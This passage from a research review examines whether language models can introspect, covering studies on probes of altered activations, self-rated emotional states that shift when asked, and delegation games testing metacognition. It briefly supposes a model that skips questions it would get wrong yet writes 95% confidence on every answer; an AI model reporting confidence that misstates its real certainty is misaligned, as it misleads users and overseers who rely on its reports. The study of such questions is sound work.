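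Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the models' internal state and their words. But a probe, a program trained on labelled examples, can find the mark that an alteration leaves even if the model can't register it. The untrained models may have had no mechanism for doing so, and training could have created one.

In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B's yes-or-no answer was that nothing had changed in all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs with a readable reply, so the answer carried no information about the alteration. But its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.620 in altered runs and 0.858 in sham runs, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647.

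"No change" was wrong in the altered runs and right in the sham runs, so the confidence also predicted errors. Since Ferrara imposed the alteration, it is reasonable to conclude that the alteration lowered the confidence. But the lower confidence isn't necessarily a report of the alteration, because disturbed activations can push a model towards lower numbers without any part of it registering the disturbance. Ferrara calls this first-order leakage. The result compares altered runs only with sham runs, so it can't show whether a random disturbance would have lowered confidence just as much.

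Ferrara also highlighted this result, the largest of eight, without correcting for having selected it. The next largest, for GLM-4-9B, scored only 0.571 at separating altered runs from sham runs.

Ferrara's study doesn't contradict Lindsey's, because it tested smaller models and mostly different kinds of alteration, such as zeroing or scaling activations, which don't insert a recognisable concept. Lindsey found that even Opus 4.1 noticed random directions in only 9 of 100 trials, with a stronger insertion. Ferrara's results therefore shouldn't be extended to frontier models. Neither study tested whether a model reports doubt about its own answers.

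### What a number measures after the question

Asking a model to report a state may also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this in eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In ten-turn conversations, they asked the models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They compared each rating with a probe's readings of the same state, taken before the question and at the token just before the rating.

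The ratings mostly followed the activations measured after the question. Where ratings and activations were clearly and positively related, the probe's reading after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.0% for its reading before the question. The question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted it by the same amount, so the shift did not depend on asking about feelings.

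Steering along a probe's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, which suggests that the models use information along these directions. The evidence that the particular direction matters is weaker, because Martorell and Bianchi compared it with random directions in only two small models. Its effect exceeded that of every random direction in 4 of 8 cases.

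The ratings also often failed to track the specific state the model was asked to rate. A rating was more closely related to the probe for the same state than to the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating followed the probe for interest (0.77 on a standardised scale) far more closely than the probe for happiness (0.10).

Martorell and Bianchi say the steering result suggests the causal relation that Comșa and Shanahan require for introspection. But Comșa and Shanahan also require an accurate description, and a happiness rating that mainly follows interest is not one.

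They tested emotional ratings, not confidence in an answer, and used only one wording for each state. The probe after the question may also partly detect the number the model is about to write. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B had already evaluated its answer before it was asked for its confidence, so the request may matter less for confidence than for emotional ratings. A direct test would measure that evaluation before and after the request and check which measurement the tag matches more closely.

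### Making the model act on what it knows

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) avoids self-reports. The approach comes from experiments with animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can skip a trial when they are unsure. The paper tests 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

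In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the number of right answers for the team. It first sees how the teammate did on earlier questions. A model that can draw on its own confidence should keep the questions it is likely to get right. Ackerman measured this likelihood in a separate test, from whether the model had answered correctly and, where token probabilities were available, from how evenly it spread them over the options. The measure of spread is the entropy,

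$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$. It is zero when the model puts everything on one option and highest when all options are equally likely.

A model could also succeed by recognising questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, question length, difficulty ratings and similar cues. For models with token probabilities, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between past correctness and the decision to answer was at most 0.3. The correlation between entropy and that decision reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

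These signals were rarely strong enough to be useful. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Many models relied at least as much on how hard a question looked as on these signals, and nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted their decisions did so in the wrong direction.

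The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt says that the model's earlier answer was wrong, without showing it, and asks for a different one. A neutral version says that the answer was lost and asks the model to choose again. If a model changes a share $n$ of its answers after the neutral prompt and $g$ in the game, its score is

$$\frac{g-n}{1-n}.$$

For example, a model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.375, while one that always avoids its earlier answer scores 1. The best models in the study changed their answers about half as much as they should have.

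Ackerman also checked whether the models were choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to their choices. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced results on both sets of questions that none of these strategies could explain.

Such games make imitation a much less likely explanation, because a model can't succeed by repeating how people talk about doubt. They also rule out explanations based on the difficulty cues that Ackerman measured. Unmeasured cues remain possible, and a developer may have trained a model to identify the kinds of question it gets wrong. An outside observer who learned the same pattern could then predict the model's decisions without access to its activations. Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may be incomplete and calls for work on model internals to identify the signal.

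A good result in the games is also weak evidence about the reliability of the same model's tags, just as keep-or-withdraw decisions were weak evidence about stated percentages in Cacioli's atlas. A model might skip the questions it is likely to get wrong and still write 95% on every answer.

A stronger test would combine the two approaches in an open-weight model that plays the Delegate Game and also writes a confidence tag. Researchers would steer the activations that seem to represent the model's confidence, without changing the text, and compare the effect with that of random steering at the same strength. If steering the confidence activations changed both the decision and the tag, and random steering changed neither, the decision and the tag would share an internal cause. If it changed only the decision, the model would be acting on a signal that isn't reflected in its tag.
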